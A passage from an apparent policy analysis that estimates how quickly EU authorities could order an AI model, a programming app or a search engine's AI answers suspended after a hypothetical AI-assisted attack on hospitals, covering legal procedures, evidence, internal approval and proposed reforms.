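| The provider's assistant: AI Office order | Day 0 | 1 to 3 weeks | Dispute over whether a risk is enough without a breach |
| The Czech app: national measures for a serious risk | Day 0 | A few days to 2 months | Staff and legal doubts, which vary by country |
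| The search engine: crisis mechanism | Day 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 weeks, plus time to apply the measures | First use of the mechanism; the company chooses the measures |
| A fine for refusing the Article 93 request | Day 24 | 1 to 2 years | Preliminary findings, access to the file and the provider's reply |

The lower estimate for the model is based on the TikTok Lite case, in which the Commission went from its first demand to a formal threat in five days. The upper estimate allows for disputed evidence and a new power. If the Commission insisted on the kind of file it prepares in competition cases, the order could take as long as the Broadcom order did.

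The minimum time for the fine assumes that the Commission requests the suspension on Monday, the provider misses a deadline on Tuesday, and the Commission sends preliminary findings on Wednesday. The provider's 21 days to reply then end on day 23.

The AI Act imposes few duties on programming apps such as the Czech one, so national authorities may not find the breach they need to ban it under the European Commission's *Article 79*. If they did find one but the case was not urgent, the hearing would delay a ban until at least day 17, or day 37 if they also gave the company the full 15 working days to correct the app. The seven-day limit for responding to incident reports, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* (a copy of this part of the Act), would not help because it applies to high-risk systems.

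The authorities would probably rely on Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation instead, and accept the risk of a legal challenge. They would not have to repeat one another's work, because Article 11(6) of the same regulation lets them use evidence from an authority in another country without further formalities. But if Belgium still had no market surveillance authority, as in June 2026, it would have nobody to use the evidence its own police had found.

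The search engine's owner could switch off its AI answers within the Board's 48 hours if it cooperated. If it refused, it could argue that the attackers had used the API and that the search engine had contributed nothing to the crisis. The Commission would then need evidence that people could get the same help from the search engine.

### Where the time goes

Gathering **evidence** would usually take the longest. The scenario is unusually favourable because the police have the attackers' exchanges with the model. More often, investigators would have only the attack software, and it is hard to tell from a program which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. The provider's logs could settle this, but an attacker may have used stolen accounts or reached the model through another company's app.

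If the provider disputed the evidence, the Commission might have to evaluate the model, and two weeks would be fast for the preparations alone.

Under Article 14 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, documents need a qualified electronic signature, and the Commission treats a document as not received if it contains malware. If a provider attached the attack program to its reply, the reply might therefore not count as received. The Commission would have to give the provider a chance to correct this, so officials should agree at the start on a safe way to transfer such files. The same article allows the Commission to define how a provider shares information in real time, which could avoid a series of letters while the attacks continue.

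Approval inside the Commission is a less visible source of delay. Its 27 members are collectively responsible for its decisions. They usually meet on Wednesdays, but can approve a text in writing between meetings or empower one member to act. The Court of Justice accepted in *AKZO* (1986) that a single commissioner could order an inspection. But in a 1994 case about a plastics cartel, it held that the members must jointly adopt a decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine.

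An order to withdraw a model falls between these two cases. It affects a company far more than an inspection does, but the Commission need not find an infringement to issue one. Written approval from all the Commissioners would be safest, and could take a few hours if their offices were ready. Before that, the Commission's lawyers and other departments would have to read the draft. Some might have good reasons to object, such as the effect on businesses that use the model or on relations with the United States.

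Weekends also postpone the start of formal deadlines. An order to stop "immediately" would probably avoid this delay because it sets no time limit, but a provider could dispute that.

Staff shortages would slow each of these steps. The people who understand the model would have to check the evidence, question the provider, advise the lawyers and brief the commissioners at the same time. Under the Omnibus, when the AI Office investigates applications, it can appoint investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree, and can ask an authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. These rules do not cover investigations of models, so the Commission would have to rely on its own staff, the scientific panel and other outside experts for those.

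Consultation and hearings cause delay mainly when the authority is unsure whether the case is urgent enough to shorten or postpone them. A cautious authority may then allow the full ten working days to reduce the risk that a court overturns its order, and the attacks could continue for two more weeks.

### Exercises, plans and proposals

Officials have not practised withdrawing an AI model in any publicly known EU exercise. The closest preparation is for cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, organises a large exercise called Cyber Europe about every two years, and the 2022 edition simulated attacks on hospitals and health services. In June 2025, the Council adopted a blueprint for how national and EU bodies should work together in a major cyber crisis.

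Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, most larger hospitals must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to national cybersecurity bodies, not the AI Office, so they would help in the scenario only if somebody recognised that the attackers had used an AI model and told the Commission.

The planned DSA incidents and crisis protocol would be of little direct use against an attack on hospitals. But Pingen reports that the Commission is preparing it with the European Board for Digital Services. The protocol could therefore get national coordinators used to acting together at short notice, which would help if the Board ever had to vote within 48 hours.

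In April 2026, Uuk proposed allowing interim measures after proceedings have opened and penalising disobedience. These remain the most specific published suggestions for faster action against models. The Commission adopted neither, and the penalty would require an amendment to the AI Act.

Such an amendment could also borrow from the Garante's emergency rule. One commissioner could order a model suspended for, say, seven days, after which the order would lapse unless all the members confirmed it. This would remove much of the delay from internal approval while limiting the damage from a mistake. A provider could reasonably object that even a week's suspension can make it lose customers permanently, so the rule would need a high threshold, such as an immediate danger to life.

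Much of the preparation requires no new law. The Commission could draw up its standing list of experts now, write template decisions that need only the facts of a case, and agree with the AI Board on a one-day written consultation. It could also ask each large provider for a contact who can switch off a model at night. It could then rehearse the whole sequence with a willing provider, ideally starting on a Friday evening.
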